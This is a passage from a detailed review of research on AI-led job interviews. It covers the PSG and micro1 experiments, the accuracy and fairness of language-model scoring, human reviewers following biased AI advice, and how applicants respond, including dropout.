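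If this explanation is right, employers with many interviewers should gain the most. An airport contractor with forty recruiters has far more variation to remove than a restaurant whose manager does all the interviewing. But the experiment did not vary consistency separately from the use of AI, so the explanation is only a plausible reading of the transcripts.

### How recruiters used the interviews

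If AI-led interviews contain better information, recruiters ought to rely on them more. At PSG they relied on them less. Jabarian and Henkel measured how strongly each score predicted an offer among applicants who came in person, comparing people one standard deviation apart, which is a typical distance from the average:

| One standard deviation higher on | Change in the chance of an offer, human-led interview | Change in the chance of an offer, AI-led interview |
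|---|---|---|
| Interview score | +9.1 points | +4.4 points |
| English test | +10.8 points | +13.6 points |
| Analytical test | +3.4 points | +3.1 points |

When recruiters conducted the interview themselves, they gave their impression of it almost as much weight as the English test. When AI led the interview, they gave the test about three times as much weight as the interview. The interview's weight fell most among recruiters who had said in the survey that they considered interviews more important than tests. Jabarian and Henkel conclude that recruiters trust an interview less when they didn't conduct it themselves. Adjusting for the recruiter, the job and applicants' characteristics reduces the difference in the weight given to interviews but doesn't eliminate it.

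This may be another reason for the better results. Earlier research that Aka and colleagues cite found that when managers overrode job test scores, the people they hired left sooner than the test's choices would have. If PSG's English test predicts well who will stay in a call centre job, its recruiters may have chosen well because they relied on the test rather than on their impressions. The AI interviewer would then have helped partly by making recruiters less sure of themselves. An employer that relies on the interview alone could not expect this benefit.

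### The micro1 experiments

At PSG, people did all the scoring. In the micro1 experiments, the software rated the applicants, which is closer to how Ribbon's product works. Aka and colleagues tested whether recruiters who see the report choose better applicants.

In the first experiment, the researchers advertised four technical jobs on LinkedIn: frontend engineer, quality assurance engineer, machine learning engineer and data engineer. They received 4,323 applications and invited everyone to an AI interview, which 1,108 people completed. They then split these 1,108 people at random into two groups. For one group, recruiters saw each person's résumé and an automatic score for how well it matched the job. For the other, recruiters also saw the AI interview report. Recruiters drew up shortlists from both groups, and a hiring manager interviewed the people on them without knowing which group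 each person came from.

Of the people recruiters shortlisted with the report, 46% passed the manager's interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it, a difference of 17.5 percentage points before rounding. The report changed recruiters' choices, as those who saw it chose people with weaker résumé scores but higher ratings from the AI.

The second experiment tested the whole process on a live vacancy for a junior frontend engineer, which drew 34,493 applications. One group of applicants went through ordinary résumé screening. The other group received an invitation to an AI interview first, and about a quarter completed it. People shortlisted from the AI group passed the final interview 20 percentage points more often than those shortlisted from the résumé group.

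These effects are large but imprecise. The standard error is 8.5 points in the first experiment and 11.8 in the second. The first result is therefore compatible with a true benefit of about 1 to 34 points, and the second with anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 43. The thousands of applications add little precision because only people who reached the final interview could pass or fail it. If the groups were equal in size, standard errors this large imply roughly 60 finalists per group in the first experiment and fewer than 40 in the second.

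It helps that the two results agree. Pooling them gives a benefit of about 18 points with a standard error of 7, which would be hard to attribute to chance. But the two experiments did not measure quite the same thing, because the second also changed which candidates were left to choose from. People who sit through a 30- to 40-minute interview with software may want a job more, and Aka and colleagues acknowledge that they have too few finalists to separate the effects of motivation and information.

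The first experiment avoids that problem because everyone in it had completed the interview. But each recruiter worked in only one group, so if the group with the reports happened to have the better recruiters, part of the 17.5 points is due to their skill rather than the reports.

The report probably helps in part by checking the claims on applicants' résumés. In the second experiment, the AI rated about 21% of those who completed the interview as "Not Familiar" with a required technical skill listed on their own résumé. A recruiter could not have identified these applicants from their résumés alone. An audit of 720 people from micro1's earlier records gave almost the same figure.

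The drawback of both experiments is that they count passing an interview with a manager as success, which doesn't measure how well someone works. People who are good at interviews may do well with both the software and the manager, whether or not they write good code. Aka and colleagues have no data on the retention or productivity of the people hired. The PSG experiment is much stronger on this point because it has retention figures and later data on productivity.

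### How far the results carry

All three experiments concern junior workers. The results are therefore relevant to Ribbon, whose customers mostly fill entry-level jobs, but they give little reason to use an AI interviewer for senior staff. Aka and colleagues tested whether seniority matters by using micro1's past records to build statistical models that predict who would pass the final interview. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who passed above one who failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding the AI interview report raised accuracy from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior candidates but only from 0.78 to 0.86 for others. They therefore treat their experimental results as the upper end of what an AI interview can achieve. Jabarian likewise told Chicago Booth that voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured jobs best.

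Even among entry-level jobs, a good result in one field may not hold in another. A call-centre interview is a sample of the work, because applicants have to speak clearly to a stranger on the telephone. Talking well is a smaller part of a packer's or cook's job. PSG's vendor had also adapted its language model with thousands of the company's own interviews, so an employer that uses a general product may not get the same quality.

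The follow-up at PSG was also short, at one month. An employee who leaves in the sixth week therefore counts as retained, even though the employer may have only just finished training them. More than half the staff in this industry can leave within a year, so a one-month figure captures only the early departures.

For these reasons, the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* treats the PSG experiment as strong causal evidence about collecting information in one setting, but not as evidence for letting software make the final selection. Ribbon customers whose recruiters review every AI interview are doing something like what PSG did, but those whose recruiters read only the top-ranked summaries are relying on a ranking that PSG never tested.

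The researchers' ties to the companies are another reason for some caution. Two of the micro1 study's four authors, Ali Ansari and Nima Yazdani, work at micro1, which sells the interviewer they evaluated. The other two, Ada Aka and Emil Palikot, list only Stanford University as their affiliation. The blind final interview limits how much bias could affect the pass rates, but it does not affect which analyses the authors chose to present.

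The researchers' ties to PSG are looser. The company supplied the data but had no say in the analysis or the decision to publish. On 1 August 2025, after the experiment ended and 17 days before the date on the paper, Jabarian became PSG's Chief AI Economist, an unpaid position, and renewed a research partnership that gives him access to its data for five years. Google Cloud, which sells AI services, contributed funding and computing. Jabarian and Henkel disclose all of this, and readers can check their work against the advance registration. Still, a researcher who depends on a company for five years of data has some reason to stay on good terms with it. The partnership should produce more results, since Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job* describes the experiment as the first of many.

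Other research teams have so far studied somewhat different questions. Avery and colleagues studied one-way recorded interviews in a field experiment with about 3,000 applicants for technology jobs in the United States. According to Aka and colleagues' summary, many applicants, especially the best qualified, dropped out when they had to do one. If two-way AI interviews put off strong applicants in the same way, an employer could choose well from those who remain and still end up with weaker staff.

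Ribbon's own published result is Ghahramani's claim that first-month retention was 15% higher among people hired at First Brands Group. The closest comparison at PSG is retention among people who started work, and the AI interviewer made no difference to it. The jobs and the software were different, so First Brands may have seen a real improvement, but the largest experiment in the field gives no reason to expect one that large.

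Most of Ribbon's customers have too few applicants to test whether AI-led interviews improve their own hiring. An employer would need nearly 12,000 applicants in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as large as PSG's, from 4.62% to 5.42% of applicants still employed after a month. The average Ribbon customer has held about 2,500 interviews in total. Dayforce could test this more easily after the acquisition, because it could combine results from many employers and, with their permission, use its payroll records to see who was still employed a year later.

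## How accurate and fair are the scores?

At PSG, the AI asked the questions and people judged the answers. Ribbon's software does both, so an employer also needs to know how good its judgements are. The evidence again comes from other companies' systems. In one large comparison, an AI tool's scores were better than professional recruiters' scores at predicting who would find a new job, though neither predicted it well. The AI's shortlist also had a very different mix of men and women.

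### What accuracy means for a score

Reliability is how consistently the software gives the same answer the same score. Agreement with human raters is how closely the software's rankings of applicants match people's rankings. Predictive validity is how closely the scores track later job performance. Researchers often report these measures as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

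Agreement between recruiters' scores and the software's doesn't show that either can predict job performance. If a warehouse's recruiters and its software both favour applicants who chat pleasantly, their scores will agree closely, but neither will identify good packers if pleasant conversation has nothing to do with packing boxes. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* similarly warns that a better result in a test on a company's own past records is evidence about the task tested and doesn't prove that the company will hire better people.

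AI interview scores can be compared with scores from structured interviews by humans. A 2022 review by Paul Sackett and colleagues put the predictive validity of structured interviews, meaning the correlation between their scores and job performance, at about 0.42, the highest of the common selection methods it covered. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, about 64% of the applicants in the top half by score would also be in the top half by performance, compared with 50% of applicants picked at random.

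For automated scoring, *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff and colleagues, 2024) found an average correlation of 0.24 across five organisations, which corresponds to about 58%. Most of its authors worked for HireVue, which sells video interviews. The gap between this result and Sackett's 0.42 is smaller than it looks, because Sackett's figure is corrected for errors in supervisors' performance ratings and HireVue's isn't. If those ratings have a reliability of about 0.6, a common assumption, Sackett's figure would be about 0.33 without the correction.

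HireVue's system used models trained specifically to score interviews. Ribbon's supplier, OpenAI, makes general-purpose language models, which may do better or worse. *A Comparative Analysis of Predictive Model and Large Language Model Approaches* (Couvillion, 2025) found higher validity for language models than for predictive models, but the sample had only 103 people.

### Would an answer get the same score twice?

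The consistency of the scores depends heavily on the model. In *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision*, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to rate ten sample interview answers, and repeated each rating 10 to 50 times. On a scale where 1 means the repeated ratings match perfectly, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 0.85 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.16.

Models from the same company also gave different ratings. GPT-5.4 Pro rated an answer about receiving tough feedback "Leaning No Hire" every time, while GPT-5.4 Mini rated it "Leaning Hire" every time. Switching models halfway through a hiring round could change the applicants' ranking even if the rubric stayed the same. Customers should ask whether Ribbon announces such changes. If it does, they could use its rescoring feature to compare everyone on the same model.

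These results probably exaggerate the problem. The ten answers came from a popular interview preparation guide, so they were probably similar in quality, and no rater can consistently rank answers that hardly differ. That similarity may also explain why 77% of all ratings were "Leaning Hire", which Zhu and colleagues interpret as a failure to use the five-point scale. Their prompt also contained no rubric, whereas Ribbon's software scores each answer against written criteria.

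### AI and recruiters on the same interviews

Software can agree closely with people when the question is easy. At micro1, an independent expert watched 60 recorded AI interviews and judged whether the applicant had shown any proficiency in each skill. Aka and colleagues report that the AI gave the same verdict for 96.1% of the skills. But if applicants lacked only one skill in ten, a program that always answered "yes" would agree with a perfect expert 90% of the time. The expert did not check the harder distinctions between junior, mid-level and senior proficiency. The result does support the narrower finding that some applicants list skills they can't demonstrate.

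Software can also learn to imitate particular raters. *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation* describes a system that scored spoken answers from 3,174 recent hires at a large technology company. Its scores correlated with those of human experts at 0.66 to 0.74, but the researchers had trained it on the experts' ratings.

Avery and colleagues ran a more demanding test, a field experiment in which 1,019 applicants for jobs as programmers, web designers and content creators recorded one-way interviews. A commercial AI tool scored the transcripts, and four professional recruiters scored the recordings by the same criteria. When all four recruiters rated the same 100 applicants, the correlation between their scores was 0.66. The correlation between the AI's scores and the recruiters' was only 0.43, so the AI's scores partly measured something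 different from the recruiters' scores.

To find out whose judgement was better, Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn about a year later. They estimated how much the chance of each outcome rose for an applicant whose score was one standard deviation higher:

| Outcome after a year | AI score | Recruiter's score |
|---|---|---|
| Had a new job or role | +7.2 points | +3.9 points |
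| Had found work, if previously unemployed | +7.9 points | +1.2 points |
| Held a senior position | +6.1 points | −1.2 points |

The AI agreed only moderately with the recruiters but predicted these outcomes better than they did. An employer that judged the tool by its agreement with recruiters would have undervalued it.

Both scores were still weak predictors. The AI's scores explained about 2% of the variation in who got a new job or role, and the recruiters' explained 0.6%. With both scores in the same model, the AI's advantage on this outcome was 5.8 points with a standard error of 3.3, which could be due to chance. The advantage for senior positions is less likely to be due to chance, but Avery and colleagues did not list that outcome in their advance plan, and some applicants may have held senior positions before they applied.

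Getting a job also doesn't show that someone does it well. Other employers decided who got these jobs, and they may favor the same kinds of answers that the AI scores highly. Some may have used the same tool, since most Fortune 100 companies use the platform that supplies it. In that case, the AI's scores would partly predict hiring decisions that the same tool had influenced.

The tool also differs from Ribbon's product. It uses an older language model to extract features from each answer and a second model, trained on more than 125,000 expert-rated interviews, to turn those features into scores. Ribbon's customers can write their own criteria, which may never have been tested.

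The clearest advantage of AI scoring in this study is consistency between applicants. The recruiters seem to have formed an impression from the first answer and kept it. Their scores for later answers correlated above 0.80 with their score for the first, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI. Some correlation is natural, since an applicant who is good at one thing may be good at another. But the recruiters' scores for later answers added almost nothing to their predictions, while the AI's predictions improved with each answer.

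The recruiters' scores also rose over the day. Avery and colleagues had assigned the interviews in random order, so the applicants rated in the evening should have been no better than those rated in the morning. Software doesn't get tired or impatient. But all four recruiters came from one firm, and recruiters elsewhere may score more consistently.

### When there is too little to score

Another 25 applicants in that experiment finished the interview but received no AI score because their answers were too short. Withholding a score is sensible, since a missing answer is not the same as a bad one. A language model may still give a low score in such cases if it is instructed to score every answer.

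Stockdale, Hickman and Liu (2026) studied how the choice of model and the wording of the prompt influence interview scores. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) cites their study and goes on to examine when an answer contains enough evidence for any recommendation. Alsayed used a language model to write answers for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations. Some described good practice, some bad practice, and others left out information that the rubric required. The final test compared several ways of assessing 216 of these answers.

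One method classified the evidence for each criterion as positive, negative or insufficient. Nine of its 200 firm recommendations differed from the reference judgements, and seven of those nine were for answers meant to be incomplete. Six of the nine advanced an applicant without enough evidence.

A simpler method did better on this measure. It averaged scores from 1 to 4, recommended advancing applicants who averaged at least 3 and rejecting those at 1.5 or less, and left the rest undecided. Only three of its 154 firm recommendations differed from the reference, but it left 29% of answers undecided, compared with 7% for the first method. An employer with enough recruiters can copy this approach by having them review applicants with middling scores.

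Alsayed also had software check that each supporting quotation appeared in the answer. This removed only one of the nine disagreements, because nearly all the quotations were genuine. The quotations Ribbon highlights may likewise be genuine without justifying the score.

The low error rates are weak evidence of accuracy with real applicants, because the same family of models wrote the answers and made most of the reference judgements, and no human expert checked them independently. The distinction between bad evidence and missing evidence is still useful. None of Ribbon's scoring formats has an obvious value for "the interview didn't cover this", so customers should find out what the software does in that case.

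### Who gets onto the shortlist

Adverse impact occurs when one protected group is selected at a markedly lower rate than another, whether or not the employer intended it. American regulators look for it using a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which a warning sign is a lower selection rate that is less than four-fifths of the higher one.

The results from Avery and colleagues can serve as an example. Men made up 59% of the applicants who completed the interview, 48.1% of the AI's top quarter and 62.9% of the recruiters' top quarter. With 1,000 applicants and a shortlist of 250, those percentages would give:

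| Shortlist | Men selected, of 590 | Women selected, of 410 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 120 (20.3%) | 130 (31.7%) | 0.64 |
| Recruiters | 157 (26.6%) | 93 (22.7%) | 0.85 |

The AI's shortlist fails the test, with men as the disadvantaged group, and the recruiters' shortlist passes. The ratio also depends on where the employer sets the cut-off, so an employer can't rely on a ratio that a vendor calculated with a different cut-off. Men made up only 42.2% of the AI's top tenth, for example, which gives a ratio of about 0.51.

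The pattern was similar for race. Applicants from underrepresented minorities, mainly Black and Hispanic people, were 32% of those who completed the interview. They made up about 37% of the applicants the AI ranked in its top quarter and 30% of those the recruiters ranked in theirs. The AI tool had no information about the applicants' gender or race.

A low ratio does not prove that the scores are wrong, because the women may have given better answers. Avery and colleagues found that the scores predicted labour market success about equally well for men and women, and for minority and other applicants. That is reassuring, but it does not show whether men and women with the same score were equally successful. If the men were more successful, the AI underrated the men.

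### How scores can become unfair

Speech recognition is one possible source of unfairness. *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection* (Hickman, Langer and colleagues, 2025) compared one human and four automatic transcription methods on two sets of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people. In nearly all the comparisons between native and non-native English speakers, white people and people of colour, and men and women, the commercial services' accuracy differed significantly. But these differences did not lead to meaningful bias in the automatic interview scores.

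This is probably because most transcription errors don't change the overall sense of an answer. That should reassure employers about average scores, but less so about individual applicants. In the warehouse example, the applicant lost her recommendation because "can" was transcribed as "can't", and errors like this can affect a few people without changing the group average. The mock interviews also didn't test what happens when an AI interviewer bases its next question on a transcription error.

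Hickman and colleagues did not examine particular dialects or speech disabilities, so their result may not hold for either. If a person stammers, the software may transcribe repeated sounds as extra words, and the AI may interrupt during a long pause.

Scoring criteria that draw on past interviews, as Dayforce says Ribbon's do, can carry over old preferences. If a warehouse has mostly hired people from other depots, software that learns from its successful interviews might reward depot experience and give a lower score to a shop worker who could learn the job in a day. This doesn't always happen. The AI tool that Avery and colleagues tested learned from human ratings, yet it scored women and minorities higher than the recruiters did. Its training data had two or three expert ratings for each interview, which may have diluted individual prejudices, and the tool could not see or hear the applicants.

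A preference for fluent or confident language is harder to remove, because the wording is part of the transcript. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) compared pairs of interview answers with equivalent content, one confident and the other hedged. Language models rated the hedged answers about a quarter lower on average. An applicant who says "I think I'd probably test the weight first" could score lower than one who says "I test the weight first", although both would do the same thing.

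The scoring instructions may have contributed to this. They told the models to consider clarity, and a hedged sentence can reasonably count as less clear. Communication is one of Ribbon's default criteria. An employer could keep it for a receptionist and remove it for a packer, but most customers use the recommended default configuration. If that configuration includes the default criteria, many may be scoring communication for jobs that barely need it.

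Removing the criterion may not be enough if fluency raises the other scores too. In *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments*, a language model scored written answers from 117 people for collaboration, communication, leadership and critical thinking, and the scores were strongly correlated. Some people may have been good at all four skills, but the model may also have been scoring the general quality of each answer four times instead of measuring each skill separately.

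Culture can affect scores in similar ways. *Invisible Filters* (2025) used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash to score 99 Indian and 95 British interview transcripts after replacing names and cities with placeholders. GPT-4o scored the British transcripts higher on all four measures: hireability, positive impression, self-promotion and storytelling. Gemini did the same on all but self-promotion. Removing names therefore does not remove every sign of a person's background. It is unclear how much of the gap was unfair, since the two groups may have differed in how well they answered, but storytelling scores are a poor basis for choosing between applicants for a job such as packing.

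### Does human review correct bad scores?

Dayforce and Ribbon both emphasise that people make the final decisions. Human review protects applicants only if the reviewers notice when the AI is wrong, and an experiment at the University of Washington suggests that they often don't. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. Some participants worked without AI, and others saw recommendations from a simulated AI with varying degrees of racial bias.

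*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) reports that participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates without AI or with unbiased recommendations. When the AI favoured a group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time, although they had the résumés and could have ignored the advice. Some were swayed by recommendations they thought were poor.

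The experiment was about résumés, and its participants had no stake in the result. HR Dive describes them as recruiters, but the university refers only to "people". Professionals who will work with the person they hire may be more careful. PSG's recruiters, for example, gave less weight to interviews that the AI conducted. But PSG's AI gave them no score, so their caution doesn't show that they would have resisted a biased score.

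The research on managers who overrode job test scores suggests that more human intervention isn't always better. To improve on the software's scores, recruiters need information it lacks or a reason to think it has made a mistake, and listening to the recording can provide both.

An employer can make review more useful by having recruiters rate some interviews before they see the AI's scores. These should include interviews with applicants at the bottom of the ranking, which recruiters would otherwise never hear. If the recruiters would have advanced many of those low-ranked applicants, the employer should investigate before rejecting anyone else based on the ranking.

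## How do applicants respond to an AI interviewer?

Most applicants at PSG accepted the AI interviewer, and most of those who had a choice preferred it to a human recruiter. At micro1, three-quarters of the people invited to an AI interview never completed it. These results conflict less than they seem to, because PSG replaced one short screening call with another, while micro1 asked for 30 to 40 minutes from people who had only sent in an application.

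### The choice at PSG

When PSG let applicants choose their interviewer, 78% of the 13,079 who did so chose the AI. Jabarian and Henkel suggest that convenience may be the main reason, since the AI could interview applicants as soon as they received the invitation. Many applicants in this industry apply to several recruitment firms at once, so an earlier interview is valuable to them.

The way PSG asked the question may also have raised the figure. People who had applied online received the question with their invitation. If they didn't answer in time, the AI called them, explained how it worked and asked them to choose. Of the online applicants, 82% picked the AI. At recruitment centres, a recruiter asked the question, and 69% picked the AI, which is lower but still a clear majority. The two groups may differ in other ways, because someone who travels to a centre may like dealing with people.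 The experiment can't show how many applicants would choose the AI if a recruiter were available just as quickly.

Most survey respondents who had this choice picked the AI interviewer, whether they thought AI would affect them positively at work (77%) or negatively (65%). Only 19% of all respondents expected a negative effect. An American employer might face a more sceptical public. In a 2023 Pew survey, about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions (cited in Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*).

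### How applicants rated the interview

PSG sent a survey to 19,200 applicants after their interviews, and 2,764 of them (14%) completed it. The table compares the answers of people whom PSG had assigned to a human or to the AI, and adds the rate at which the two groups accepted job offers:

| Measure | Human recruiter | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Would recommend PSG to a friend (1 to 10) | 8.84 | 8.97 |
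| Felt discriminated against because of gender | 5.98% | 3.30% |
| Positive written comments | 52% | 71% |
| Negative written comments | 30% | 14% |
| Accepted a job offer | 94% | 92% |

The differences in the first and last rows could easily be due to chance. Applicants also gave the two kinds of interview similar ratings for fairness, stress and comfort. They found the AI's questions slightly more relevant but the conversation less natural.

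The discrimination result is more fragile than it looks from the percentages, because only 22 people in the human group reported discrimination, and about 12 would have at the AI group's rate. The 2025 draft of the paper gives counts of 62 out of 1,818 people in the AI group (3.4%) and 22 out of 346 in the human group (6.4%), which don't match the published percentages. Adding the people who reported discrimination to those totals gives exactly the published figures, so the error is probably in the totals. The question also measures only the discrimination that applicants notice. They can hear a recruiter's tone change during a call, but can't see a program or a reviewer mark them down afterwards.

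The low response rate is a bigger problem. Applicants who hung up on the AI had little reason to fill in a questionnaire about it, and even fewer people wrote comments. Jabarian and Henkel did check whether applicants were flattering PSG in the hope of a job. They randomly sent some invitations straight after the interview and others after the hiring decision, and found no difference in the answers. This check doesn't account for the people who never replied. The offer acceptance rate avoids this problem because it covers everyone who received an offer, but it too leaves out people who gave up earlier.

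Some developers give the interviewer a face to make the conversation feel more natural. *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which an animated interviewer asked four spoken questions for a customer support job and responded in real time. The researchers randomly varied whether the avatar matched the participant's race and whether it matched their sex, to see how this influenced perceptions of the interview. Ribbon's voices can also suggest age, sex and origin, so an employer is making a choice about these traits even if it keeps the default voice.

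### Refusals and lost interest

PSG's AI told applicants at the start of each call that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision. In 5% of the AI-led interviews, the applicant then said they were unwilling to continue.

That figure counts only people who said so. Jabarian and Henkel also classed 12% of the AI-led interviews as "disengaged", meaning that the applicant was unresponsive, distracted or uninterested, compared with 7% of the human-led ones. The applicant was unavailable in another 14% of AI-led interviews, compared with 9% of human-led ones. The AI may just have called some of these applicants at a bad time. The comparison is rough because the transcripts cover a much smaller share of the human-led interviews. Still, if the AI caused the whole difference in disengagement, it put off about one applicant in ten rather than one in twenty.

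PSG's hiring gains are net of these losses, so an employer with plenty of applicants may not mind them. But a person who refuses an AI interview may miss out on a job, and PSG's results include little information about who refused.

### Why dropout was so much higher elsewhere

The two studies with high dropout differ from PSG's in almost every respect that could matter to an applicant:

| | PSG | micro1, second experiment | One-way interview experiment |
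|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Call-centre staff in the Philippines | Junior frontend engineer | Programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States |
| Format | Two-way telephone call | Two-way online interview with a short coding task | Recorded answers to fixed questions |
| Length | 10 to 20 minutes | 30 to 40 minutes | Five answers of up to two minutes each |
| Who judged the interview | A recruiter | Software, then a recruiter | Software or the hiring team |
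| What the comparison group had to do | Talk to a recruiter | Nothing more at this stage | Click a link, or attend a live video interview |
| People lost | 5% of AI-led interviews ended in an open refusal | 75% did not complete it | 60% did not complete it |

The figures in the last row measure different things. PSG's 5% is the share of conversations that ended in a refusal, so it leaves out people who never answered the phone. The other two figures include everyone who was invited and didn't finish, for whatever reason.

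At micro1, 19,133 of the 25,536 applicants invited to an AI interview for one junior job did not complete it. Aka and colleagues had no comparison group invited to a human-led interview of the same length, so they can't say how much of the dropout was due to the AI. Many of the same people might also have skipped a half-hour telephone call with a recruiter, since an interview takes far more effort than an application.

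The applicants who dropped out differed little on paper from those who stayed. Women and people with more experience were slightly more likely to leave, and people with a bachelor's degree or a better résumé score were slightly less likely. Together, these factors explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. People also didn't seem to leave because they expected to fail, since an applicant's predicted chance of passing had no clear relationship with dropping out once Aka and colleagues had allowed for the résumé and other characteristics.

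Motivation is a better explanation for the dropout. Five months later, the researchers looked up a sample of applicants on LinkedIn. Of those who had completed the AI interview and failed it, 21% reported a new job, compared with 16% of those who had never completed it. Neither group had advanced at micro1, so the difference suggests that those who completed the interview were looking harder for work. They may also have been better at the work in ways their résumés didn't show. Aka and colleagues mention a dislike of algorithms as another possible cause, but their data cannot separate its effect from those of the other causes.

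Avery and colleagues had better comparison groups. They advertised three kinds of technology job in April 2024 and told all 3,296 applicants that they had passed the first stage. One group only had to click a link to confirm their interest, and 85% did. A second group had to attend a live interview on Zoom, and 68% did. The rest had to record a one-way interview, and 40% finished it. The one-way interview therefore led 53% of the applicants who would otherwise have continued to drop out, even though it needed no appointment. The Zoom group had 94 people, so its figure is less precise, but the gap between 68% and 40% is too large to be due to chance.

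Applicants in the one-way group were put off mainly by talking to a recorder. Aka and colleagues describe the dropout as the effect of an AI-evaluated interview, which is too narrow. About half of the group had been told in their invitation that the hiring team, not AI, would assess their answers, and they dropped out almost as often as those told that AI would. AI evaluation lowered completion by three percentage points, which could be due to chance, while asking for video instead of sound alone lowered it by six.

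Aka and colleagues also write that the loss was concentrated among the best-qualified applicants, but the numbers support this less clearly. Among applicants with the top tenth of résumé scores, continuation fell from 92% to 44%, about the same proportional drop as for all applicants. Among the most experienced tenth, it fell further, from 89% to 36%. A safer conclusion is that the interview failed to screen out weak applicants and lost strong ones at least as fast. Women were as likely as men to click the link but five percentage points less likely to finish the one-way interview. The AI tool in this study later scored women higher than the recruiters did, so an employer using it would have shortlisted a higher share of women, even though the interview had reduced their share of the pool. Avery and colleagues found no similar gap by race.

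### What an invitation tells the applicant

To find out why people dropped out, Avery and colleagues showed job advertisements to 606 people with suitable skills and asked them to imagine an invitation to either a one-way or a live interview. The two groups expected similar pay, working conditions and effort. But the one-way group thought that 35% of applicants had received an invitation, compared with 21% in the live group, and rated the process less fair (6.6 against 7.8 out of 10). These two beliefs accounted for most of the difference in how likely people said they were to take part. Discomfort with technology had no clear effect.

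The belief about competition makes sense because interviewing by software costs the employer almost nothing, so an invitation no longer suggests that the applicant has a good chance. In a further test, the researchers told one group that 75% of applicants had been invited and another that only 3% had. The first group put their likelihood of taking part at 6.5 out of 10, and the second put it at 8.5. The difference was about as large for live interviews as for one-way ones.

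This complicates the case that Ribbon's founders and investors make for interviewing every applicant, because each interview is worth less to the applicant when an employer interviews more people for the same number of jobs. PSG probably avoided this problem because it hires continuously and makes an offer to anyone who meets its standard. A warehouse with 50 vacancies and 600 applicants is closer to the situation that people in the test disliked.

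Telling people that AI will be used can also discourage them before any interview. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, found that participation was about a quarter lower when jobseekers were told that AI would match them to employers than when they were told that humans would, or weren't told either way. Avery and colleagues found a smaller effect for AI evaluation. This may be because the people they studied had already applied and passed a first screening, so they had more reason to continue.

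### Can a choice of interviewer hurt applicants?

In the paper *Choice as Signal*, Jabarian and the economist Pëllumb Reshidi argue that letting applicants choose a human interviewer instead of an AI can leave weaker applicants worse off, even though the option seems to help people who dislike AI interviews. Their argument combines the PSG data with a mathematical model of how employers and applicants behave. Chicago Booth summarises it in *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*.

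At PSG, applicants who chose the AI interviewer scored slightly lower on the tests than those who chose a recruiter. They averaged 3.14 versus 3.37 out of 6 in English, and 47.5 versus 49.8 out of 100 on the analytical test. An employer could therefore use the choice as some evidence of ability.

Suppose, for example, that half of all applicants are strong, and that 70% of strong applicants and 90% of weak ones choose the AI. Of every 200 applicants, 160 choose the AI, and 70 of those (44%) are strong. Of the 40 who choose a human, 30 (75%) are strong. An employer that knows this will estimate, before the interview, that anyone who chose the AI has a 44% chance of being strong, instead of the 50% it would have assumed for everyone. Averaged over both choices, the employer's initial estimate is now 53% for a strong applicant and 47% for a weak one. Weak applicants are therefore worse off on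 average before the interview begins, and so is a strong applicant who chose the AI because it could call that evening.

Jabarian and Reshidi compare three situations in which applicants choose their interviewer. If the employer ignores the choice, applicants pick the interviewer that makes them look better. More people get hired, including more poor matches, so workers gain and the employer loses. If the employer uses the choice and applicants don't realise it, the employer hires more accurately, strong applicants gain and weak ones lose. If everyone understands what the choice reveals, applicants choose more strategically and the gains shrink, but weaker applicants still do worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

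These are results of a model, and PSG's test scores give it only modest support. Applicants who chose the AI and those who chose a human differed by less than a quarter of a point in English, and most of the differences between people who chose an interviewer and people who were assigned the same one disappeared after adjustment. An employer can also limit the harm by hiding the choice from whoever makes the decision. PSG did this for people who applied online, but its recruiters knew the choices of those who came in person. According to the model, hiding the choice leaves the employer worse off, so applicants can't count on it. Simulations instead favoured having both a human and an AI take part in the screening.

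### What applicants say in surveys

The most widely reported figures come from a survey by Greenhouse, which sells recruiting software and promotes voice AI for hiring. HR Tech Edge's *AI Job Interviews Go Mainstream* reports that 63% of the 2,950 job seekers surveyed had been through an AI interview. *Nearly 4 in 10 job candidates have bailed on a hiring round* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that 38% had abandoned an application over an AI interview.

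This 38% isn't directly comparable with the 5% who refused at PSG, because it counts people who have ever walked away, while the PSG figure counts single interviews. Someone with a 5% chance of refusing each AI interview would have about a 40% chance of refusing at least once in ten interviews. The same people probably refuse repeatedly, so this calculation doesn't prove that the two figures agree, but it does show that a large share of people can have walked away at least once even when most interviews go ahead.

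The survey also doesn't support the idea that applicants see AI as less biased. Recruiting Headlines' *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* reports that 36% had felt age bias from both human and AI interviewers, and 27% had felt racial or ethnic bias from both. It also reports that 70% of job seekers didn't know in advance that AI was involved. PSG's applicants found out at the start of the call, which may be one reason they reacted more calmly.

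Polls about AI in hiring more generally are also negative. TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI* (August 2026) covered a YouGov poll in which 64% of Britons rejected the use of AI to filter job applications. But 70% preferred a face-to-face interview to a video call, so part of the objection to AI interviews may be to remote interviews in general.

Who makes the decision seems to matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues showed 1,919 American job seekers pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which one they would rather face. Each feature varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much it changed the chance that people would choose a system:

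| Feature of the system | Change in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
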